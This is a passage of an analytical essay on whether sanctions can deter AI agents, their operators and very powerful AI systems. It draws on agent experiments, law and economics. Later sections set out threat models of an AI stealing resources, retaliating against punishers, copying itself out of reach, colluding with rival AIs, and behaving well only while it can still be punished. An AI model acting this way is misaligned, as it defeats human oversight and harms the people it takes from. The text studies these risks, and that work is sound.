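Most of the twelve models were small or inexpensive ones from 2025 and 2026 that a company might adapt for its own use, and all are much less capable than today's strongest. *Law in Silico*, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, provides similar evidence. Its agents committed fewer simulated crimes in one-off decisions when they believed the punishment was more severe.

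### Insensitive models, or agents with nothing to lose

The view that language models are insensitive to sanctions fits only some of these results. On this view, a model continues a text in the way its prompt and training suggest, and a penalty only adds a few words to that text. This is consistent with the behavior of Teo's models and Anchor, but not with that of Gemini 3 Flash, whose choices swung back and forth with the size of the fine, or Grok 3, which appears to have needed a manager to keep contributing.

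The agents that ignored sanctions may instead have had nothing at stake, and the prompts support this reading. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own earnings, and Okamoto and colleagues told theirs to watch the company's costs. Penalties threatened those goals, and the agents changed their behaviour. In the version of the game that Teo used to test punishment, the prompt explained how players gained and lost tokens but didn't tell the agents to want any. Anchor had a goal, but sanctions didn't hinder it and may have advanced it.

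This second reading fits the evidence better, but nobody has tested it properly. The experiments gave agents different goals, but they also used different models, games and penalties. Qwen models also responded weakly in both sets of public goods games, even though Qwen Plus was told to maximise its earnings. Poor enforcement may partly explain this, since copies of Qwen Plus contributed in 91 to 95 percent of decisions when a different model managed them. A better experiment would give the same agent the same opportunities to offend, and vary only the size of the penalty and whether it threatened something the agent was told to protect.

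If the second reading is right, whether outsiders can deter an agent depends heavily on the operator who writes its prompt. If the operator tells the agent to protect its marketplace rating, a bad rating becomes a real penalty. But the operator can also tell it to ignore ratings, or to treat every ban as an obstacle to get around. Emulated stakes from training might survive such instructions, since the operator did not put them there. However, none of these experiments tested whether an agent would still try to protect its standing after its operator had told it not to.

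## Sanctioning the people and companies that run AI agents

The operator of an AI agent usually has money, a reputation and a memory, even if the agent has none of them. A company that paid a large fine last year will remember it this year, even if its agents have no record of it. The company can also change what its agents do by rewriting their prompts, taking away a tool or switching them off. Penalising the operator can therefore work even if the agent doesn't care about penalties.

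According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

To sanction an operator, outsiders have to find out who it is, and the operator has to own something it would mind losing. With both included, the deterrence condition becomes:

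chance of tracing the operator × the penalty, or everything the operator can lose if that is less ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a violation earns an operator $12,000 and outsiders trace one violation in ten. The penalty then has to be $120,000 to deter violations. An operator with only $50,000 cannot pay that, so no fine will deter it. If outsiders traced one violation in three, a penalty of $36,000 would be enough, and this operator could pay it. Better tracing can therefore make deterrence possible when an operator could not pay a larger fine.

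### Cheap new identities

People can sometimes sanction an operator without knowing the operator's real name. If an account has a lasting record, others can refuse to deal with it after it misbehaves, and the operator loses the account's good reputation. This stops working when operators can freely open new accounts.

Friedman and Resnick (1999; final journal version 2001) worked out how much harm this does in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet a random partner in each round and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 1 unit each, and two defectors earn nothing. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can look up what any name has done before.

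If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who defects gains 1 unit but then loses more than that when the next partner defects in return, so almost everyone cooperates. If players can change their names for free, a defector takes the 2 units and comes back as a newcomer with a clean record.

The group can defend itself by treating newcomers badly. Established players sometimes defect on newcomers, who put up with it, so players no longer gain by starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". It also hurts honest newcomers. If a share *a* of the players is new in each round, average earnings fall short of those under full cooperation by *a* ÷ (2 − *a*), or about 5 percent when a tenth of the players are new and 14 percent when a quarter are. Friedman and Resnick prove that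 no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

They also describe a real case in which a girl who claimed to be 15 deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, and the group began to check that members had premature babies. Some newcomers found the suspicion off-putting.

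AI agents probably make the problem worse. An operator can open a new account for each task, so newcomers could easily outnumber established accounts. In the model, each player has only one name at a time, but an operator may run a thousand agents at once. The operator could keep a clean record on a few accounts for work that needs a good reputation and use the rest to break the rules.

Charging for each new account is the obvious remedy, but the fee affects rich and poor players very differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care about a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor players do, so a fee that would stop a wealthy player from discarding names keeps the poor players out altogether. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a large technology company from abandoning an account would exclude almost every hobbyist.

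Their preferred solution is an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier for a given marketplace or forum and never issues a replacement, so no one can escape a bad record by getting a new identifier. A form of encrypted signature protects people's privacy by preventing even the intermediary from knowing which identifier belongs to whom. Other members trust anyone with such an identifier until that person misbehaves, and refuse to cooperate with everyone else. The weak point is that someone could collect several identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities.

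For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the identifier to the operator rather than to each agent. Otherwise, an operator could escape a bad reputation by starting another copy. The scheme also protects only reputation. It hides the holder's name by design, so someone who has suffered serious harm still wouldn't know whom to sue.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

Blycha and colleagues focus on that second problem. Existing technical standards let agents connect to tools and to one another. These standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had any right to do so.

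They propose a register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. The responsible person's authority over the agent could also be used to end its permission to act. Organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems.

The scheme depends on this last rule, which resembles the way Friedman and Resnick's players treat anyone without a permanent identifier. An operator who wants to hide has no reason to register unless most places refuse unregistered agents. The operator in the matplotlib incident, who came forward by choice, could have run the same agent unregistered on any project that didn't check, and small volunteer projects are the least able to check.

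Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework are a limit, and that testing it in practice is an open question. They designed the framework themselves, and so far the case for it rests on argument rather than practical results. The register would also take some privacy away from honest operators, which Friedman and Resnick's scheme was meant to preserve.

Even a perfect register could lead an injured person to a company with an empty bank account.

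### When the operator cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the legal term "judgment proof" for anyone who cannot pay in full the damages that a court orders, and shows how this weakens deterrence. A person who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 either way.

Suppose that a company's AI agent has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and that a safeguard costing $150,000 would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $500,000 of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on how much the company owns and on the liability rule:

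| Company's assets | Expected saving if it must always pay for harm | Expected saving if it pays only when it skipped the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

A company with $10 million buys the safeguard under either rule. A company with $2 million doesn't buy it if it must always pay for harm, because it would spend $150,000 to save $100,000. Raising the damages to $10 billion wouldn't change this calculation.

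The second rule, which lawyers call negligence, works better for the middle company. A company that has taken proper care pays nothing, so the safeguard removes the whole risk of being sued instead of half of it. The smallest company skips the safeguard under both rules. Shavell proves that, in general, the negligence rule induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than the first rule does, but also fails once an operator has little enough to lose. The negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care is, which is harder for a new kind of AI agent than for a lorry.

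Insurance alone doesn't solve the problem, because a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid without insurance.

A government can make insurance compulsory. If insurers can see how careful each operator is, they will charge careless ones more, which restores the incentive to take care. If they can't, an insured operator may take less care than before, because it no longer risks even its own assets. A minimum asset requirement avoids that problem, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that it can shut out some small operators whose activities would be worthwhile. For AI agents, the choice between these two remedies depends a good deal on whether insurers can get reliable logs of what the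 agents did and how their operators supervised them.

Courts can also hold a richer party responsible, such as a parent company. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the richer party can control the one who causes the harm. The supplier of a model is a tempting target because it often has far more money than the operator. A supplier can cut off a reckless customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights. Making it pay in the second case might discourage publication without making any existing operator more careful.

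Finally, the state can threaten individuals with prison or set safety rules in advance. Prison deters people even when their companies have no money left, but it is expensive and requires a guilty person to convict. How well safety rules work depends on how well the regulator writes them.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, is a useful test case because it faced serious legal penalties and then ran out of money. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states then began to investigate the company. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

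Accounts of Character.ai's finances indicate that the sanctions did not destroy the company. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites the chief executive's sworn declaration that the company had revenue of $5.3 million and an operating loss of between $8 million and $9 million in August 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them.

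Lawsuits and regulators also hurt the company by scaring investors away, according to Rijo's summary of the declaration. The company was losing $8 million a month and needed investors to survive, so their reluctance may have mattered more than any damages a court had ordered. But a chief executive explaining a bankruptcy has an interest in blaming outsiders, and the losses may also have deterred investors.

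The penalties also seem to have changed how the company treated children. After the lawsuit and the investigations, it restricted open-ended chats for users under 18 from October 2025, and eventually ended them. It did this while already losing money, so the judgment-proof problem hadn't removed all of its reasons to respond. We cannot tell how much of the change came from fear of damages rather than pressure from regulators, bad publicity or its managers' own concern.

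The sale illustrates Shavell's limit more clearly. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026, the winning bidder for the platform offered just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids total about $52 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. If a court now ordered the company to pay $500 million to people it had harmed, those people could collect only a small fraction of it.

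The buyer wouldn't have to make up the difference, because the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law permits, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims can seek a share of the sale money, while the service continues under a new owner. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

A sale like this is partly like a player changing names to escape penalties, because the penalties stay with the old company and the new owner starts without them. The old owners lose nearly everything, whereas a player who changes names loses nothing, but the activity that led to the sanctions can continue. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors, which the company had adopted voluntarily. The company replies that the buyer has committed to high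 safety standards and that no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred. A court order binding the buyer would be more reliable than this promise.

### Fines that large companies can afford

A very large operator can pay almost any fine, so whether a fine deters it depends on how the fine compares with the gain from breaking the rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may fine companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

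A fine imposed now would therefore depend on revenue in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of just over $400 billion that year, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or roughly a month's profit. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion, so its maximum would be around $400 million.

These sums are large, but even if the Commission caught every violation and always imposed the maximum fine, a company would profit from breaking the rules whenever doing so added more than 3 percent of its previous year's revenue to its profits. If the Commission caught half of violations, the threshold would be 1.5 percent.

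Because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's sales, fast growth makes it even smaller relative to current revenue. If a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year, its maximum fine is $300 million, only 1 percent of its current revenue. This matters most for a company that thinks an early release will win it a lasting share of the market, because it would weigh the fine against profits it hopes to make for many years.

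The same rule can set a fine too large for a small company to pay. A start-up with €10 million in revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which may be more than everything it owns. Shavell's argument then implies that the part it cannot pay adds no deterrence.

Besides fining a company, the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most large developers would probably lose far more from exclusion from the European market than from a 3 percent fine. But European customers would lose the model too, so Europe, like a player who pays to punish, would bear part of the loss. A company whose model many European businesses depend on could therefore reasonably doubt that the Commission would go through with it.

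### The fine on X and the American visa bans

Punishing a large company can also bring a state into the dispute. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. X then belonged to xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The Commission found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts. It also objected that X kept poor records of advertising and made it hard for researchers to get data.

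On 23 December, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The other four led organisations that monitor or campaign against online hate and disinformation.

The bans only partly fit the definition of counter-punishment. None of the five people had imposed the fine. Breton was responsible for the EU's digital rules when the Commission opened its case against X, but he left more than a year before the decision. The other four had no power to fine anybody. The State Department had also announced its policy of visa restrictions for foreign "censorship" in May 2025, months before the fine, so the fine did not prompt the policy.

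The US government said it barred these people for their part in getting platforms to restrict speech, and it regards European regulation as a central way of doing that. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had called the fine on X an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. The bans are therefore best described as counter-punishment for years of European pressure on platforms. Apart from the timing, the evidence that they were revenge for this particular fine is weak.

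The US government sees the bans as a defence against a European attack on free speech, so it would reject the word "punishment" for what Europe did, or at least deny that it was deserved. People in the experiments also retaliated much more often when they disagreed about what the rule was.

Unlike in the laboratory, the party that retaliated in this dispute wasn't the one that was fined. X could not have barred anyone from the United States. A company that is no stronger than its regulator may still be dangerous to punish if a powerful government takes its side. The threat of retaliation can also extend to companies that had no part in the punishment. A week before the bans, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules as it had. The companies it named included Mistral, a French AI developer.

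The bans also fell on individuals. The Commission can withstand much more American retaliation than a researcher with family or work in the United States can. If fear of retaliation works as it does in the experiments, it will first silence the people who gather evidence against companies, leaving the Commission with less evidence to act on. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

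The same government has also sanctioned a leading AI developer in its own country. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The order may have been meant to prevent harm rather than to punish past conduct. Officials often use export controls, which restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, for that purpose. Either way, the company suffered a heavy loss when its best products disappeared for 19 days, and every other developer could see it.

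Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so no order was needed. The company may have agreed with the government's reasons, or it may have seen what happened to companies that the government decided to stop. When a threat is credible, cooperation is often the only visible result, so counting the government's orders underestimates its power.

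The case is strong evidence that a government can still punish a leading AI company. Anthropic had staff, offices and customers within the government's jurisdiction, and it provided its models through servers it controlled. Officials therefore didn't need to match a fine to the company's gain or find many people willing to share the burden of punishing it. They would have had much less success with a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded, or with a company in a hostile country.

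The Commerce Department may not use this power well. It could stop a careful developer as easily as a reckless one, and a company that cannot predict which conduct will bring an order has little reason to improve. Companies can also bribe or lobby officials. Together with the visa bans, the case suggests that what a company can get away with depends partly on which government opposes it and which is willing to defend it.

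### Boycotts, staff protests and bad publicity

Most people cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, so they can only stop buying from it, refuse to work for it or criticise it. There is little evidence on whether this changes what AI companies do. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, and none of those below includes a comparison between a company that faced a protest and a similar company that did not.

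Customers have left at least one company in noticeable numbers. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense, and critics called for a boycott. TechCrunch reported an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that American removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent from one day to the next. The jump is large, but the removals on an ordinary day are a tiny share of all users, and a one-day figure doesn't show how many people came back. It also doesn't show how much revenue OpenAI lost over the following months compared with the value of the contract, which is what matters for deterrence.

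Employees have had clearer success. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that commitment in February 2025. The protest probably changed Google's behaviour for several years, since the company gave way while staff were still protesting. The effect ended after the pressure had faded and Google's managers saw the market differently.

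An AI company's staff can withhold their labor, which is hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. No boycott has changed an AI company's behavior so quickly. But the employees were defending their chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him, and many of them held shares whose value was at risk. Staff can be a powerful check on leaders whose actions they object to, but they can also protect leaders from others.

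Employees also left Character.AI, though apparently not in protest. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's reporting, says that many quit because they doubted the company would survive. That employees left and investors stayed away suggests that bad publicity does the most damage to a company that already needs other people's confidence to keep going. Companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for their AI from other profits, are much less exposed.

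## The argument that sanctions fail above some level of power

Google and Meta can put up with a good deal of criticism, but a government can still fine them or order them to withdraw a model. A future AI system might be strong enough to ignore governments too. The argument that sanctions would then be useless has four premises:

1. A sanction deters an agent only if the agent expects to lose more from it than it gains by breaking the rule.
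2. People impose a sanction only if doing so costs them less, retaliation included, than letting the harm stand.
3. As an agent becomes more capable, it expects to lose less from sanctions, and imposing them costs people more.
4. Nothing except sanctions restrains the agent.

The conclusion is that above some level of power, sanctions do nothing and the agent breaks every rule that it profits from breaking.

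This doesn't quite follow, because the expected loss could shrink as the agent grows more capable but always stay larger than the gain. Sanctions would then weaken without ever failing. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that growing power eventually makes the penalty either too small to deter the agent or too burdensome to impose.

### Hume and Hart on unequal power

The argument is much older than AI. In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined people living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought justice would not apply between the two groups and the creatures could own nothing, because people could take whatever they wanted. In the AI version of the argument, people are the weak creatures. Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's creatures can obey, give up possessions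 and resent their inferior position, yet have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties.

Hume thought that the strong ought to treat the creatures gently, and that only compassion and kindness would restrain them. His own example shows how unreliable this restraint is. Europeans, he wrote, felt so superior to Native Americans that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

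The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treats rough equality as a foundation of law in "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argues that people need rules of mutual restraint because nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", he writes. Someone far stronger who needed less rest might gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint. If the rule-breakers were stronger than everyone who supported the rules, attempts to punish them would fail and would be at least as dangerous as the behaviour they were meant to stop. The weak would then have to submit on the best terms they could get.

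An AI agent doesn't sleep, and it might be able to use copies of itself in place of the followers a human tyrant depends on, who may desert.

Hart saw such inequality between states. For centuries, he writes, differences in strength made organised sanctions between states impossible and kept law away from the issues that states considered vital. States traditionally enforced their rights by acting on their own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, much like players in a peer punishment game. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, writes that others can enforce international law against weak, defeated or unpopular countries, but perhaps not at all against strong ones. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. Raponi (2015), in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*,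 notes that these vetoes have severely limited the Council's power to enforce the law.

Even so, strong states sign treaties, and in disputes they appeal to treaties and precedents. This is one of Hart's reasons for counting international law as law. Sceptics reply that states comply only when it suits them. If the sceptics are right, self-interest can still produce some rule-following where sanctions fail, but only as long as the strong benefit from it.

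### A model of credible sanctions

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the problem as a game between people and an AI system that does not care about human welfare. The system wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the system. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing power, or keep a deposit it had paid as a guarantee of good behaviour.

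| What happens | Result for the AI system | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the zinc | *E* | their best result |
| It steals and people do nothing | *S* | −*H* |
| It steals and people punish it | −*P* | −*C* |

Thompson assumes that *S* > *E* > −*P*, so the system does best if it gets away with theft and worst if people punish it. The penalty is therefore always large enough to deter theft, provided that people will impose it. They will do so only if punishing costs them less than the theft:

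- If *C* < *H*, people would punish a theft. The system foresees this and buys the zinc.
- If *C* > *H*, people would not punish a theft. The system foresees this too, and steals.

Suppose that the system gains $40 million by buying the zinc and $100 million by stealing it, but loses $50 million overall if people punish the theft. People lose $90 million if they leave the theft unpunished and $30 million if they punish it, so they will punish it. The system then has to choose between gaining $40 million and losing $50 million, so it buys the zinc.

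If a more capable version could respond to punishment by shutting down part of the power grid, the cost of punishing it would rise to $150 million. People would rather lose $90 million than $150 million, so they would do nothing, and the system would steal. The $50 million penalty would still be large enough to deter the system, but the threat would no longer be credible. In this example, the threshold is a punishment cost of $90 million.

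The system could also become too expensive to punish simply by being useful. If hospitals and banks relied on it, switching it off might cost people $150 million even if it never retaliated.

Small thefts could go unpunished even below the threshold. When punishing costs $30 million, people will ignore a theft that costs them $20 million, but ten such thefts would cost them $200 million. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some harm, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive. But a system that knew the cost of enforcement could keep every theft just below it. People would have to punish the thefts together, as a series.

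The threshold is also less sharp if the system can't be sure whether people will punish it. With the numbers above, stealing earns it no more on average than buying once the chance of punishment reaches 40 percent, because 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. So people might still deter it even if they would probably back down.

### Punishing at a loss

The model assumes that people punish only when it pays. In the laboratory, many players punished strangers they would never meet again, apparently out of anger. A government known to react this way could credibly threaten to punish the system even if doing so cost $150 million. It might also have good reason to punish at a loss if the system could steal every year. Five thefts would cost $450 million, so paying $150 million once would be worthwhile if it ended the thefts.

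These considerations raise the level of power at which sanctions fail, but they don't eliminate it. Players punished much less when the target could hit back, so we can rely least on people to punish at a loss when punishing is most dangerous. Paying $150 million also makes sense only if it ends the thefts and doesn't start a feud. If the system could respond by killing millions of people, no plausible number of thefts would justify provoking it.

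### Whether more power always weakens sanctions

A more powerful agent threatens more people, so more people have a reason to act together. Suppose that ten countries each stand to lose $90 million to the system, and that punishing it would cost $150 million. No country would pay that alone, but together they stand to lose $900 million, and splitting the cost equally would come to $15 million each. In this case, greater power raises both the harm that people want to prevent and the cost of preventing it.

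But a coalition cannot grow once everyone has joined, while the agent's power may keep increasing. The agent could also stop the coalition from forming by offering some countries a better deal or by threatening whichever country acts first. It only needs to keep out enough countries that the rest would lose more by acting than by giving in.

#### Dependence on hardware and trade

Even a very capable AI system needs chips, electricity and somewhere to run. People who could never outwit it might still be able to cut off its electricity, so an agent can be strong in some respects and easy to hurt in others. Hart similarly wonders whether nuclear weapons would even out the inequality between states if every state had them.

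States can also penalise a stronger state without using force. Raponi describes "outcasting", a term from the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in which members of an international agreement deny its benefits to a state that breaks the rules. The equivalent for an AI system might be to deny it data, payments or computing power. A capable system would have good reason to rely less on others for these things, for example by copying itself onto machines that its critics cannot reach.

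Thompson argues that dependence would restrain an AI system even if people could not punish it at all. A system that takes everything this year leaves people with little reason to produce as much next year. If it takes everything, it gains *S* this year and a smaller amount, *s*, in every later year. If it takes a moderate share, it gains *T* every year. It will prefer the moderate share if:

*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

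*δ* is the value the system places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. If *S* is 100, *T* is 80 and *s* is 50, *δ* must be at least 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. A system that valued next year's dollar at 30 cents would take everything at once.

Thompson expects a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans) to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. Some researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the near future, hoping it would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire because an impatient system has less reason to leave people anything.

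People would have some bargaining power even over a system that had only one chance to take what they own. It cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so they could produce only what they needed to live on until it paid them in advance. Anyone who expects theft already has a selfish reason to produce less, so withholding production avoids the second-order free riding that weakens punishment. The system will pay if it values the goods it would receive later more than whatever else it could do with its time.

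This protects people much less than a sanction would. A system that takes a moderate share every year is still stealing, and it decides how much to take. Thompson acknowledges that people become worse off as their position weakens, and applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would feed and educate slaves if this made them more productive.

The restraint also disappears if the system doesn't need what people make. Thompson argues that a system that was better than people at everything would still leave simple production to them, because its own computing power would have more valuable uses. But even with this comparative advantage, what people make might be worth less to the system than the land and energy they use, in which case it would gain by taking both for itself. If a self-sufficient system harmed people as a side effect, Thompson suggests that they could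 pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

#### Other AI agents as punishers

Other AI systems might be strong enough to punish an AI that people could not. This would restore something like Hart's rough equality, at least among the AI systems. Some of today's models are already capable of a simple form of enforcement, as shown by the AI managers that kept other agents contributing in public goods games.

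The rivals in Thompson's model don't punish one another, but they still limit theft by giving people an alternative. If one system takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and the first system's income falls in later years. The condition for moderation is the same as before, except that the thief loses later income because production has moved rather than stopped.

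Thompson lists collusion between the systems as one way people could lose this escape. Two systems might agree to take the same large share, so that nobody gained by moving. Each would have an incentive to take slightly less and attract the other's producers, as members of a human cartel have an incentive to cut their prices. But systems that could monitor each other closely might keep to their agreement better than companies do. Thompson doesn't work out which outcome is more likely.

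A powerful system might also have trouble controlling its own subordinates. Thompson cites a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that an AI might refrain from trying to seize all resources because it could not control the other AIs it delegated the task to. Thompson sets this possibility aside by assuming the system is strong enough to control them.

Even if AI systems enforced rules on one another, the rules might not protect people. Hart points out that a society can survive while denying some of its members the protection of its rules, as slave-owning societies did. Evenly matched AI systems would have reason to respect one another's property, but not necessarily the property of people who could not retaliate.

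### What a sanction tells bystanders

A sanction can be useful even if its target barely notices it, because it shows everyone else what the rule is and that people take it seriously. Hart thought the main purpose of legal sanctions was to guarantee that people who obey willingly do not lose out to those who don't. A fine too small to change a giant company's behaviour might still influence smaller companies that are watching.

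There is good evidence that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, asked participants to move a circle across a computer screen. Participants started with 20 money units and lost one every second. The rule was to wait at a red traffic light until it turned green, which cost them about half of what they could have earned. They were anonymous, and going through on red carried no penalty and affected no one else.

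In one version, 7,312 people could also see between one and six other circles, which replayed the moves of earlier participants. Of those who saw no other circles, 77 percent waited. In groups of two or more circles, a single rule-breaker lowered that share by about 8 percentage points. The share fell to 55 percent when all six circles broke the rule, but changed little when everyone obeyed. When participants then repeated the task once on their own, those who had seen only rule-breakers were about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none. A related experiment in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations led to further violations.

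Another 490 people judged how acceptable it was to follow or break the rule. Seeing others break it made going through on red seem less inappropriate, but didn't make waiting seem less appropriate. A powerful agent that openly breaks a rule may therefore do harm beyond the breach itself by weakening the rule for everyone else. This gives people a reason to put more resources into punishing it than the direct harm alone would justify, which raises the threshold in Thompson's model.

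Nobody in the traffic-light experiment saw another participant being punished, so the results don't show that a sanction would have undone the damage. The AI purchasing assistants complied more often after reading about another company's fine, which is more relevant evidence, but the news may only have raised their estimate of how likely a fine was.

Sanctions on a very powerful agent still affect bystanders, so it is too strong to say they do nothing. But this effect doesn't stop the powerful agent, which is what the argument is mainly about. A token penalty might even backfire, as small fines did with some of the purchasing assistants.

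### Following rules without fear of punishment

The same research gives strong evidence that people don't need the threat of a penalty to follow a rule. In the basic version of the traffic-light task, 70 percent of participants waited. When participants first had to answer questions showing that they understood how much waiting would cost them, 58 percent still did. In a further experiment, Gächter and colleagues added reasons to obey one at a time:

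| Consequence of breaking the rule | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The charity loses $1, and there is a 10% chance of losing all one's money | 62% |
| The charity loses $1, and there is a 90% chance of losing all one's money | 78% |

The deterrence condition alone predicts these results poorly. Waiting cost participants about half of their possible earnings, a much larger expected loss than a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so people who cared only about money should have gone through on red in the first three versions. More than half of the participants waited anyway. In the last version, where waiting clearly paid more, 22 percent still broke the rule. Gächter and colleagues estimate that when breaking the rule had no consequences, about 27 percent would have waited whatever others did or thought. They attribute this to respect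 for the rule itself.

Hart thought that powerful people could also follow rules because they consider them proper. His example was judges, who he thought follow the rules of their office mainly for this reason and not because they fear punishment. Kanowitz (1966) explains this example in *The Place of Sanctions in Professor H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law*, though he disputes parts of Hart's theory.

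The immune players in the laboratory are a counterexample, since they gradually cooperated less once nobody could fine them. Participants who did the traffic-light task three times, always alone, showed no such decline. Among those who had answered the questions about costs, 50 percent waited the first time, 63 percent the second and 59 percent the third. This may be because the traffic-light task had an explicit rule, while players in public goods games usually have to decide for themselves how much they ought to give. Three attempts may also have been too few for respect for the rule to wear off. The immune players had at least six rounds, and they could see that they were earning more than the people around them.

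The temptation was also small, because following the rule meant giving up half of the reward for a task that lasts seconds. Giving up a fortune or control of a country would be much harder. The experiments show that many people will follow a pointless rule at a small cost, but they don't measure how many would follow an important one if breaking it would make them rich and nobody could stop them.

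An AI system would have to get its respect for rules from its training or its instructions. Some models follow costly rules without any threat, as Gemini 3 Flash did when its prompt mentioned no fine. Thompson assumes a system that gives human welfare no weight, so nothing but sanctions restrains it, but this may not be true of real AI systems.

It will be hard to tell in advance whether an AI system would keep behaving well once people could no longer punish it or switch it off. While they still can, it may behave well because it respects the rules or because it expects to suffer for breaking them, and both motives produce the same behaviour. In the Lausanne experiment, it became clear how many players would stop cooperating only once they were immune to punishment. People might learn how a very powerful AI system would behave only when they could no longer do anything about it.
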